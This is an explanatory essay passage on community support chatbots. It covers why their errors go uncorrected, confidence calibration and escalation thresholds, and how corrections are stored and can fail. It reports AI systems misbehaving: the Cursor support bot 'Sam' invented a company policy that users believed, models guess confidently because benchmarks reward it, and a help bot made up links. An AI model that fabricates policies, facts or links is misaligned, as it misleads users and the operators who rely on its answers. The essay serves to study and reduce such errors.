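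People also report correct answers. When paid reviewers looked at messages that BlenderBot 3's users had disliked, they disagreed with 21% of the dislikes. In the invented example, suppose one reader in 500 wrongly downvotes a correct answer. With 368 correct answers a week and ten readers for each, there would be about 7 false reports a week, slightly more than the 6 real ones. An operator who opens the list of downvoted answers and finds mostly correct ones may stop looking at it.

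### Why silence is not approval

In this example, about 387 answers a week receive no complaint, and 26 of them (nearly 7%) are wrong. The error rate for all answers is 8%, so readers can infer very little about whether an answer is true from the lack of complaints.

Readers often give no feedback on an answer, even when a person wrote it. *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (2018) examined 267 answers on Brainly, a homework-help site, and found that 43% had received no rating, thanks, comment or other feedback. Presumably some readers were satisfied, some had left, and some couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

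Some users take a bot's continued presence as a sign of approval. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models, and a bot called RunLLM answers questions on its forum. In the thread *What is the deal with the runllm bot?*, a user asked whether the vLLM team endorsed the bot's answers. The user said it had done surprisingly well on several questions but had completely missed the point of one of theirs. The bot replied that, as far as it knew, nothing in the project's documentation explicitly confirmed an endorsement. Another user assumed the team had approved the bot, because otherwise they would have banned it already.

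That was a reasonable guess about the bot's presence on the forum, but maintainers can allow a bot to post without checking its answers. They may have approved this one as a service and then read only a few threads. Nobody who replied claimed to speak for them.

The person who had asked the question later wrote that they were no longer sceptical, because replying to the bot had eventually got them a pretty good answer. That solved their problem, but the poor first answer could still mislead anyone who stopped reading there, and the forum now had one fewer person watching for the bot's mistakes.

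A project can avoid some of this confusion by stating in the bot's profile who runs it, whether anyone checks its answers, and where to report a wrong one. It can also give knowledgeable members a reaction that means "I have checked this". Readers could then tell a verified answer from one that nobody has objected to.

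## Why confident errors escape correction

In April 2025, a chatbot that answered support email for the code editor Cursor made up a company policy. Users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another, and one of them emailed support. The chatbot, using the name "Sam", soon replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

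The user didn't suspect that Sam was a bot, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), and the reply sounded official. When the user posted about it on Reddit, other customers took the post as confirmation that Cursor had changed its rules, and Fortune reports a wave of cancellations. The post spread the error at first, but it also exposed it, because it reached people who had always used several machines and eventually reached the company, which apologised. Moderators of the Cursor forum later deleted the original message. If they had deleted it within minutes, the made-up policy might have lasted much longer.

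Sam's error was also easier to correct because it disrupted a habit that many programmers cared about, and because someone at the company knew the right answer. A wrong answer about an obscure game setting may sound just as certain, but it lacks these advantages.

### Wording, internal confidence and the chance of being right

People use "confidence" to mean the tone of an answer, a number inside the software, or the chance that the answer is right. A bot can write "this is a core security feature" in a confident tone regardless of that number or the chance that the statement is right.

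The model's internal confidence is a probability that a program can read out but that members normally never see. For a multiple-choice question, it is the probability the model gives to the letter it picks. For a short answer, a program can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of "true". To find the model's actual chance of being right, someone has to check a batch of its answers against the truth.

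A model is calibrated when its internal confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose a bot gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6. If 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, the bot is perfectly calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

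Calibrated confidence scores don't always help people catch errors. If a program answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, its scores are calibrated, but nobody could use them to find the 25 wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, therefore distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

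The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example with two groups, the right answer scores higher 48% of the time, the two tie 44% of the time, and the wrong answer scores higher 8% of the time, so the AUC is 0.70. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

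The example also contains five wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9. These errors are expected even with correct calibration, which means that one in ten answers at this confidence is wrong. A community that trusts every answer at 0.9 will post these five wrong answers along with the correct ones.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

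They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to produce text like its training data. Spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times, so models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one often enough can only produce a plausible date. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

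Community servers are full of facts that probably appeared once or never in the model's training data, such as who runs the Tuesday event or which plugin version broke the doors in someone's virtual world. Retrieval can supply these facts, but when the search misses the right page, the model generates a plausible answer instead.

The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability p of being right therefore averages p points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

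Counting only right answers can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, compares two of its models on a set of factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

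Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t and take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

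Training on human ratings adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training then makes the confident, fluent ones more common. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this kind of training and noticeably less so afterwards.

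False answers are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program which answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never makes anything up. Such a bot may be the better choice for a server where most questions are about the rules and the event calendar. But it can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, and communities want a language model mainly to handle those.

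### How often current models answer without knowing

Models have become much better at avoiding confident errors in a year. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The score rises for right answers, falls for wrong ones and doesn't change when a model declines to answer, so zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three of the models tested in 2025 scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. On the revised question set in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

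The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it didn't get right. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5. This means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or answered in part on the rest.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly. If the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, it got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. On a hundred questions like these, a community that switched from Claude Fable 5.1 to Gemini 4 Carbon would lose about nine right answers and avoid about seventeen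 wrong ones. That looks like a good trade where wrong answers tend to go uncorrected, but people are likely to notice the model with the most right answers.

Newer versions don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and, as a result, gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In smaller models, too, how much a model knows is fairly separate from how often it declines to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two free models that a volunteer could run at home, each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama made things up in 30% of cases and Gemma in 59%, because Llama declined more often. Models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half of the questions.

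Made-up names, such as the nonexistent PETSc solver KSPBurb, are a particular risk in software support. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models, mostly older open ones, about concepts that don't exist. The models explained what the made-up concept meant in 33.4% of cases, but when asked whether it existed, they were wrong in only 16.2%. An operator could therefore have the bot's program ask the model whether each unfamiliar name in a question exists before asking what it does. Error rates varied much more between models than between the two questions, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

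Bigger or newer models may not solve this problem. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) generated about 40,000 answers with each of five models and counted references to software packages that don't exist. The share ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best of the five did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a similar 2024 test.

A support bot's error rate could be well below or above these figures. In general knowledge tests, the model mostly answers from memory, whereas a bot with retrieval can consult documents. The tests resemble the bot's situation most closely when its documents don't cover the question.

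### How readers judge an answer they can't check

A reader who doesn't know the answer has only the text to go by. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy this way. They showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

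In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations in the models' usual style.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The software contained a moderately good signal about which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached readers, who did slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

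The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. They began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. With GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Readers trusted the unsure versions much less. They also trusted longer explanations more, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

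Support bots tend to write long answers with headings and numbered steps. If members react as these participants did, the extra text makes a false answer more persuasive but no easier to spot. Asking the bot for short answers takes little effort and leaves less for a knowledgeable reader to check.

The participants had little specialist knowledge, and those who judged the trivia answers had agreed not to look anything up, so the results apply better to newcomers than to veterans who have written the documentation. However, a model's errors misled even the trained physicians in the earlier diagnosis experiment. The models are also old, but newer ones write at least as fluently.

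Suspecting that an answer is wrong is also different from knowing the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A member who vaguely suspects an answer is wrong should therefore probably report it to someone who knows the subject before replacing it.

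### Escalation by confidence threshold

Since the software has a better signal of an answer's reliability than its readers do, an operator can use that signal to choose which answers the bot posts. The bot computes a confidence score for each answer and posts the answer if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person, which is called escalation. This puts scarce human attention on the doubtful cases.

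The operator first needs a confidence score. Steyvers and colleagues take it from the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The operator can ask the model how sure it is on any service, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found this less accurate. Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The three different birthdays would show that the model was guessing. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUC of 0.79 for a method of this kind across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and put the usual range for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85.

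The numbers below are invented, and take up the earlier example of a bot that gives 400 answers a week, 32 of them wrong.

| Threshold | Answers sent to a person | Wrong ones among them | Wrong answers still posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 12 | 20 of 340 |
| Medium | 150 | 20 | 12 of 250 |
| High | 268 | 28 | 4 of 132 |

With the low threshold, 20 of the 32 wrong answers score above it and the bot posts them. Only 12 go to a person for review, along with 48 right answers. Raising the threshold catches more errors, but it adds many more right answers than wrong ones to what people must review. Moving from medium to high catches eight more errors and sends people 110 more right answers. At the high threshold, people handle two-thirds of all questions, so the bot saves them little work.

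This trade-off comes from weak discrimination between right and wrong answers, so better calibration wouldn't remove it. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUC of 0.71. To get its error rate down to 5%, they had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, the best they consider realistic, the loss was still about 28%. It fell below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95, far above that of any method they found for questions of this kind. They conjecture that models may never separate true from false answers perfectly, because models often lack the necessary information.

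Retrieved documents can make the confidence score less reliable. The score measures how confident the model is in an answer given the text it has been given, so if the bot retrieves a page that is two years out of date, the model will give the false answer with high confidence. Yona and colleagues call confident errors like this "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them, which in a community server usually means a better document.

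Readers must then catch the wrong answers that score above the threshold, which are probably the ones they are worst at recognising. In the earlier reporting model, if confident wording halves the share of readers who can recognise an error, each reader's chance of reporting it falls from 2% to 1%. The chance of at least one report from ten readers falls from about 18% to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Readers would therefore report about two of the 20 wrong answers the bot posts under the low threshold, and the other 18 would stay up.

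The community is still better off with escalation. Without it, readers reported about six of the 32 errors, whereas now 12 reach a person directly and readers report two more. This assumes that whoever receives an escalated question recognises the error, which experience with draft review gives reason to doubt.

The threshold removes mostly shaky answers, including the absurd ones that would have reminded members that the bot makes mistakes. Without those reminders, members may also check less, like reviewers who have seen a long run of good drafts.

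### Hedged wording

If readers follow the wording so closely, the wording could show them how uncertain the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing the second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low scores and "I am sure" with high ones. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with all three models. However, no participant used a bot that worked this way throughout.

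However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. The hedge gave them reason to doubt the answer but didn't provide the right one. This matters less in a community server, because someone who doubts the answer can ask somebody else. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines to answer should guide people to reliable information. A support bot could link to the right help channel.

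Yona and colleagues favour hedging over refusal because it keeps the useful guesses. They think "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again, but they admit that current models are poor at hedging this way. They also warn that hedging every answer equally gives readers no information about any particular one. The standard notice that AI can make mistakes is accurate, but it has this weakness because many bots print it under every reply, right or wrong.

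Hedges based on the internal score miss the same errors the score misses. In the example, the chatbot would say "I am sure" when making the 20 confident errors, and readers who had learned that this phrase usually goes with right answers would have even less reason to check. Matching hedges to the score helps with the errors that escalation could also have caught, but may make the rest slightly harder to catch.

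Operators can try to get the same effect by instructing the bot to say when it doesn't know. This can work quite well on clear cases. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction reduced GPT-4o's made-up answers to zero on a set of 50 questions, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. With only 50 questions, the true rate of made-up answers could still be as high as about 6%.

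Other instructions may instead encourage overconfidence. Many templates begin by telling the bot that it is an "expert" in some subject, though they would work just as well without that word. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that overconfidence is a particular concern when a model plays an expert, since people may then trust wrong outputs without good reason.

### Cited sources

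A link to the source lets readers check the answer without already knowing it, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not do. It is most useful to a bystander who half remembers the documentation and can confirm a suspicion in a few seconds. The link also shows the operator which document to correct.

Cursor's case suggests how requiring a bot to link to its source could have worked. No page described a limit of one device per subscription, so the bot could only have declined to answer, invented an address, or linked to an irrelevant page. Software can catch an invented address, as Slackbot's link check does, but a person has to open an irrelevant page to catch the error.

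Readers probably don't check links often, since they rarely even click a rating, and opening a page and finding the relevant paragraph is more work. Links may even make an answer seem more reliable to people who never open them, just as longer explanations raised trust without improving judgement in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. That study didn't test links, so this is only a guess, but it is a reason not to count links alone as a check.

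Answers would be easier to check if the operator had the bot quote the one sentence that supports its answer, and had ordinary software confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the linked document. Readers could then compare the answer with the quotation without leaving the channel. This check would catch made-up quotations, but not a real sentence about a different version of the software. A quotation from an outdated page would also make an error look especially well supported.

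### A second model as checker

The operator can also have a second language model check whether each answer is right before the bot posts it. Some theory supports this. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, generating valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether a given answer is valid, so a model may recognise a falsehood that it could also have produced. The *PhantomBench* results also support it, since models were wrong half as often when asked whether a concept exists as when asked to explain it. GPT-4o's score of 0.78 in Steyvers and colleagues' trivia test came from a simple check of this kind, in which the model judged its own answers.

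The same proof shows that a model can't judge a fact that follows no pattern and that it hasn't learned, and this inability produces the false answers. A second model from another company has usually trained on much of the same public text, so it is likely to lack the same obscure facts about a small game or plugin. If it also reads the same outdated document, it will approve the error. Yona and colleagues cite an attempt to train models to "confess" to their failures, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations.

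Checkers may also be swayed by style, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with models that act as judges. Such checkers might pass a well-written falsehood and object to a blunt but correct reply.

Suppose a checker reviews the 340 answers that score above the low threshold and flags half of the 20 wrong ones, along with 10% of the 320 right ones. People then have 42 more answers to read each week, ten of them wrong, which is a slightly better yield than the threshold gave. If the two models share most of their blind spots and the checker flags only five of the wrong answers, people will read 37 answers to find five errors, and they may well stop reading the flagged answers.

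A checker is more useful when it has information the first model lacked. It could search the newest release notes separately, or receive the results of the code tests and manual lookups described earlier. The checker has no source for facts that exist only in members' heads until the operator gets them written down.

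## How a correction is stored, and why the error returns

In an invented example, a chat server for players of a building game has a bot that tells people moving to a new computer to copy the old Saves folder. Since version 2, though, the game has kept players' worlds in a folder called Worlds, so anyone who follows the bot's advice and then wipes the old computer loses everything they have built. A member replies with the right folder. Whether the next person gets the right answer depends on where that reply is stored.

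### Six places for a correction

| Place | Who can usually write there | How long it lasts | Which later questions it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Anyone who can post in it | Until the conversation ends or grows too long | Follow-up questions in the same conversation |
| The bot's memory, if it has one | The bot's program, often at a user's request | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Later questions from the same user or server |
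| Correction entry | The operator, and any members the operator allows | Until someone edits or deletes it | Questions similar enough to retrieve it |
| Source documents | Whoever maintains them | Until the next revision | Every question for which the bot retrieves the page |
| Instructions | The operator | Until someone rewrites them | Every question |
| The model's training | The company that makes the model, or an operator who runs an open one | As long as the bot uses that model | Possibly every question, with side effects |

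A correction is easiest to write in the current conversation, but the wrong answer is already there, which makes it harder to change. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and supplied a sentence with a different answer. When the sentence came with the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted its answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the user supplied the sentence as a new source after the model had already answered, those rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and DeepSeek V3's rate was only 53%.

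The supplied sentences were invented alternatives, so the experiment measured how readily models accept what a text says, rather than how well they learn from a true correction. Still, it suggests that someone who can't get the bot to accept a correction about the Worlds folder should open a new conversation and include the correction in the question.

A bot with a memory saves notes and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. If it keeps separate notes for each user, the member who corrected it will get the right answer, while everyone else still gets the wrong one. That member may well mistakenly tell the others that the problem is solved.

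A correction entry is a corrected answer in the bot's document store, where the bot can retrieve it for anyone who asks. The bot may still retrieve other documents instead, including the one that caused the mistake. Fixing that document removes the source of the error, but the person who can fix it may be a wiki editor or the game's developer, who may not have heard of the bot.

The model receives the instructions with every question, without retrieval, so a line there about the Worlds folder would reach it however people phrased the question. This suits a handful of dangerous errors, but a server with two hundred corrections can't sensibly put them all in the instructions. Changing the instructions can also alter unrelated answers, which is why some communities test and vote on changes.

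### How Kapa and CrawlChat store a correction

To correct an answer in Kapa, an operator opens a past conversation and clicks "Improve This Answer". An editor appears with the original question and answer filled in, and the operator rewrites the answer. A checkbox records whether the bot could have answered from its existing documents. The software saves the question and new answer in a source called Corrected Responses, where the operator can edit or delete them.

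The maker's help page *How to Use the "Improve This Answer" Feature* describes corrections as entering the index immediately but requires a review before the bot can use them. If an operator submits a correction and forgets the review, the bot's answers may not change.

Another of Kapa's help pages, *Troubleshooting and improving Kapa's answers*, makes clear that the feature adds a new source and doesn't fix problems in the primary ones. Kapa recommends it for rare questions and as a quick fix while someone updates the documentation. Before choosing a remedy, the operator is supposed to open the list of sources behind the bad answer and work out which of four things happened:

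- The store had no relevant document.
- The bot used a document that was wrong or out of date.
- The search found something related but not the best passage.
- The model had good passages and misread them.

In the invented server, the list would show an old guide to moving worlds, and the operator would know that the guide needs repair.

In CrawlChat, adding a puzzle-piece reaction to a member's reply saves the reply straight from the channel. CrawlChat describes this as something moderators do. An operator can also click "Correct it" beside a logged answer and type the right one, which the software saves in a separate group from the other documents.

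Kapa's entry contains both the question and the answer, whereas CrawlChat mentions saving only the marked message. Chat replies are often short, and one like "no, it's Worlds now" doesn't mention moving to a new computer. If the software saves only those words, a search may never match them to the next person's question. A reply that makes sense on its own would work better: "To move your worlds to a new computer, copy the Worlds folder. The Saves folder is only for version 1."

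These are the makers' descriptions of their own products. Neither company's help pages give a figure for how often a corrected error comes back.

### New phrasings

The question "How do I move my world to a new PC?" will probably retrieve an entry written for it. Someone who writes "reinstalled windows, everything gone, help" needs the same information but uses hardly any of the same words. Embeddings are meant to match texts by meaning, but a vague question may still be closer to a page about installing the game. One reason Kapa lists for a correction failing to appear is that the user's question isn't similar enough.

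The right passage can be in the store and still not reach the model. *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base* (Smith, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two examples from the PETSc developers' tests. One question was whether PETSc's linear solvers could handle a matrix that isn't square. The documentation names a solver for this, KSPLSQR, but plain retrieval missed that passage and the answer recommended more complicated methods. On another question, the model made up a command-line option because retrieval had missed the paragraph about the real one. Reranking found the passage in both cases. The developers also added a simple keyword match, so if a question contains a name that has its own manual page, the software adds that page to the search results.

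An example with invented numbers shows how much a missed phrasing can cost. Members of the game server ask about moving their worlds 15 times a week, in various wordings, and the bot answers wrongly 60% of the time, which makes 9 errors. The operator saves a correction entry. Retrieval finds it for 70% of the phrasings, and the model always follows it when it does. The other 30% of phrasings account for 4.5 questions a week, and the bot still gets 60% of those wrong:

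15 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.7 errors a week.

That is a good result for a few minutes' work, but the error still occurs, and it has become harder to notice. In the earlier reporting model, with ten readers per answer, the chance of at least one report in a given week falls from about 84% with 9 errors to about 42% with 2.7.

Operators can also be misled when they test a correction by asking the original question again, because that wording is the most likely to retrieve the entry. A better check is to try several real phrasings from the log. The operator can then add any that fail to the entry as alternative questions.

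### An outdated document beside the entry

When the search does find the entry, it may also find the old guide. The model then receives one passage that names the Worlds folder and another that names the Saves folder, often with no sign of which is newer.

The old guide may have an advantage over the correction. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier experiments in which models given conflicting passages tended to follow the one that agreed with their training data. A public guide from version 1 had years to spread across forums and wikis before the model's makers collected that data, whereas the correction may be a week old. So the model may well have learned the old folder in training too.

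Suppose the guide comes up alongside the entry every time, and the model follows the entry in only half of those cases. In the other half it answers as it did before, wrongly 60% of the time. The entry comes up for 10.5 questions a week, so this adds 10.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 3.2 errors, to the 2.7 from missed phrasings. The total is nearly 6 errors a week, so the operator's patch has removed only about a third of the original errors.

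This problem is harder for software with several supported versions, because the old guide is still right for some people. Kapa advises using only the latest version's documentation if possible, putting the version number in each title, and running a separate bot for each major version if older ones have to stay. It also advises removing old support tickets, which can contain outdated answers.

### When the model doesn't follow the entry

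A model can also give an answer from its own knowledge that nothing in the retrieved text supports. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse on questions requiring knowledge when the supplied text contradicted what they had learned, and that they still relied on their own knowledge when the task required them to use only the text.

Jeripity Venkata's results with newer models are more encouraging for correction entries, which normally arrive with the question, before the model has answered. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed text supplied at that point almost every time, and how well known the fact was made little difference. It mattered more after the model had answered, when Claude accepted the new answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 72% of the most popular ones. Most facts about a small community are obscure, so the model should have little prior knowledge that conflicts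 with a correction.

A subject's popularity may not be the best guide to how strongly a model resists correction about software, though. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata didn't find the same pattern, but his questions were mostly about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film. The location of a game's folders does change, so a chatbot is probably harder to correct about it.

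The way someone writes the entry may also matter. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies. In one, researchers swapped a single name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. He attributes the gap to coherence, because the other details in a passage with one swapped name still fit the original answer. The studies also used different models from different years, so coherence may not explain the whole gap. But it takes little effort to write a fresh explanation of where version 2 keeps its worlds, instead of changing one word in a paragraph that otherwise describes version 1.

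Changing the wording of the instructions had the largest effect in his experiments. On a smaller set of 100 questions, all five models almost always followed the document when he told them to use only the document. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek still followed it 71% of the time.

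A support bot that ignores its corrections may therefore only need an instruction to answer from the retrieved text. But the same instruction also makes the model follow the old guide more closely. If the store contains both the guide and the corrections, the operator also has to tell the model that corrections take precedence, and the program has to label them so the model can identify them.

### Editing the model itself

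If the model has learned the wrong folder, one possible fix is knowledge editing, a family of methods that adjust some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining it. Only an operator who runs an open model can do this, because users of a commercial service can't reach the weights.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that under realistic conditions, these methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across the six tested, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10%. Much of the earlier success came from how researchers had tested the methods. The usual test gave the model each correct word of the answer as it went along and cut off the output at the length of the right answer, so a model that started correctly and then went wrong could still pass. If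 a community corrected its bot this way for a year or two, later corrections could undo most of the earlier ones.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* whether an edited model really prefers the new answer. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, a small open model, then gave it multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and the new answer. The table shows how often the model picked the new one.

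| Model | No passage | Passage supporting the old answer | Passage supporting the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| Edited with AlphaEdit, the best of three methods | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |

The edit worked fairly well until the model received a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model then did worse than the unedited one. In the game server, an edit could therefore fail when the bot retrieves the old guide. The researchers also changed the facts and then changed them back, as might happen when members disagree about a correction. After the last round, the model picked the restored answer only 56.8% of the time.

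The unedited model with a supporting passage did better than the best edited model without one. At least for a small model, giving it the right text seems more effective than changing its weights, and anyone who can edit the document store can add that text.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for editing in a newer study, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They applied two older methods to Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, and the edits held for about 99% of reworded questions. This is an advantage over a correction entry, which can miss a new phrasing. When people asked the edited models ordinary questions in a chat, the models could often combine the new fact with others they had already learned.

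The edits also affected answers to different questions about the same subject. On these, the model ranked the inserted answer above the correct one in 67% of cases with one method and 75% with the other. After an edit about where the game stores worlds, the bot might name the Worlds folder when someone asks where to find their screenshots. The operator would then have replaced one recurring error with several new ones that nobody had thought to test for.

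### Updates that undo the fix

A correction can work for months and then stop. Many operators import documents from a website or wiki and refresh them on a schedule. If someone fixed the imported copy but not the original page, the next refresh restores the old text. A new embedding model changes which passages count as similar, so phrasings of a question that used to retrieve the corrected entry may no longer do so. A new language model may follow retrieved text less closely, or it may follow it more closely and repeat errors from an outdated page that the old model did not use.

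A correction can also become outdated when the game changes. If version 3 moves the worlds again, the entry about the Worlds folder will be wrong, and the operator may have told the model to follow it over the guide, which someone has since updated. A date and version number in each entry make outdated entries easier to catch, and deleting an entry once the guide is right prevents the problem.

These changes have little to do with the original error, so the person making them has no reason to think of it. Members who remember correcting the bot may assume their correction never worked and not bother next time.

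### The bot's answers as its own sources

A bot that searches old threads, as Kapa suggests, can retrieve its own mistakes along with members' good answers. Zapier's *Add new Discord messages to Hansei knowledge base when posted to channel* is an automation that copies each new message in a channel into a document store. Unless the operator filters out the bot's messages, a wrong answer could enter the store soon after the bot posts it. CrawlChat's *How to add AI Chatbot for your docs* describes a command that tells the bot to "learn" from a conversation, which saves the whole thread. If the thread began with a wrong answer from the bot, that answer is presumably saved along with the correction. The full thread might give the model enough context to favor the correction, but the two can end up in different chunks, and the bot may then retrieve only the wrong answer.

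The false copies can also outnumber the true one. In the example, before the operator saved a correction, the bot gave 9 wrong answers a week. If it had indexed them for ten weeks, the store would contain 90 messages naming the Saves folder and one entry naming the Worlds folder. The PETSc bot passes four passages to the model after reranking. In a bot with the same limit, the false messages could fill all four places, particularly since each is a direct reply to a question like the new one. Deleting the messages from the channel won't necessarily delete the copies in the store.

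Leaving the bot's messages out of the index prevents this. CommunityOne lets a server choose which channels and which members' messages to sync, with those members' consent, so an operator could include the people who know the game well and leave out the bot. The PETSc developers keep a database of questions and answers that they eventually want to feed back into retrieval, and people can score each answer and mark the incorrect parts. Feeding the answers back would preserve the bot's good ones, but the developers would have to keep up with the scoring for it to be safe.

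### Faults that one correction can't cover

Discourse, which makes forum software of the same name, has a help bot that answers questions about its product. A frequent user complained on the company's forum that the bot often made up links. This is one user's impression, without a count, but it illustrates a way errors can recur that has little to do with retrieval. The bot can invent a different address each time, so a correction entry for one false link doesn't prevent the next. A link check like Slackbot's would catch invented links that lead nowhere.

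A broken link can also come from the documentation itself, though it looks the same to readers. Kapa's bot passes on links from the documentation without checking whether they work. The operator can find the page containing the dead link in the list of sources and fix it there, which should stop the error.

### Repairing the document and saving a test question

Correction entries leave the old guide in place. Suppose that 8 of the 9 weekly errors came from that guide and the other occurred when the model guessed after a failed search. Correcting the guide would leave about one error a week, compared with 2.7 if volunteers only added the entry. Correcting the guide works for the odd phrasings because the search that used to find the wrong folder now finds the right one. It also fixes answers to other questions that depend on the guide, such as how to back up a world or where to put one that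 a friend has sent, and it helps people who read the guide without asking the bot.

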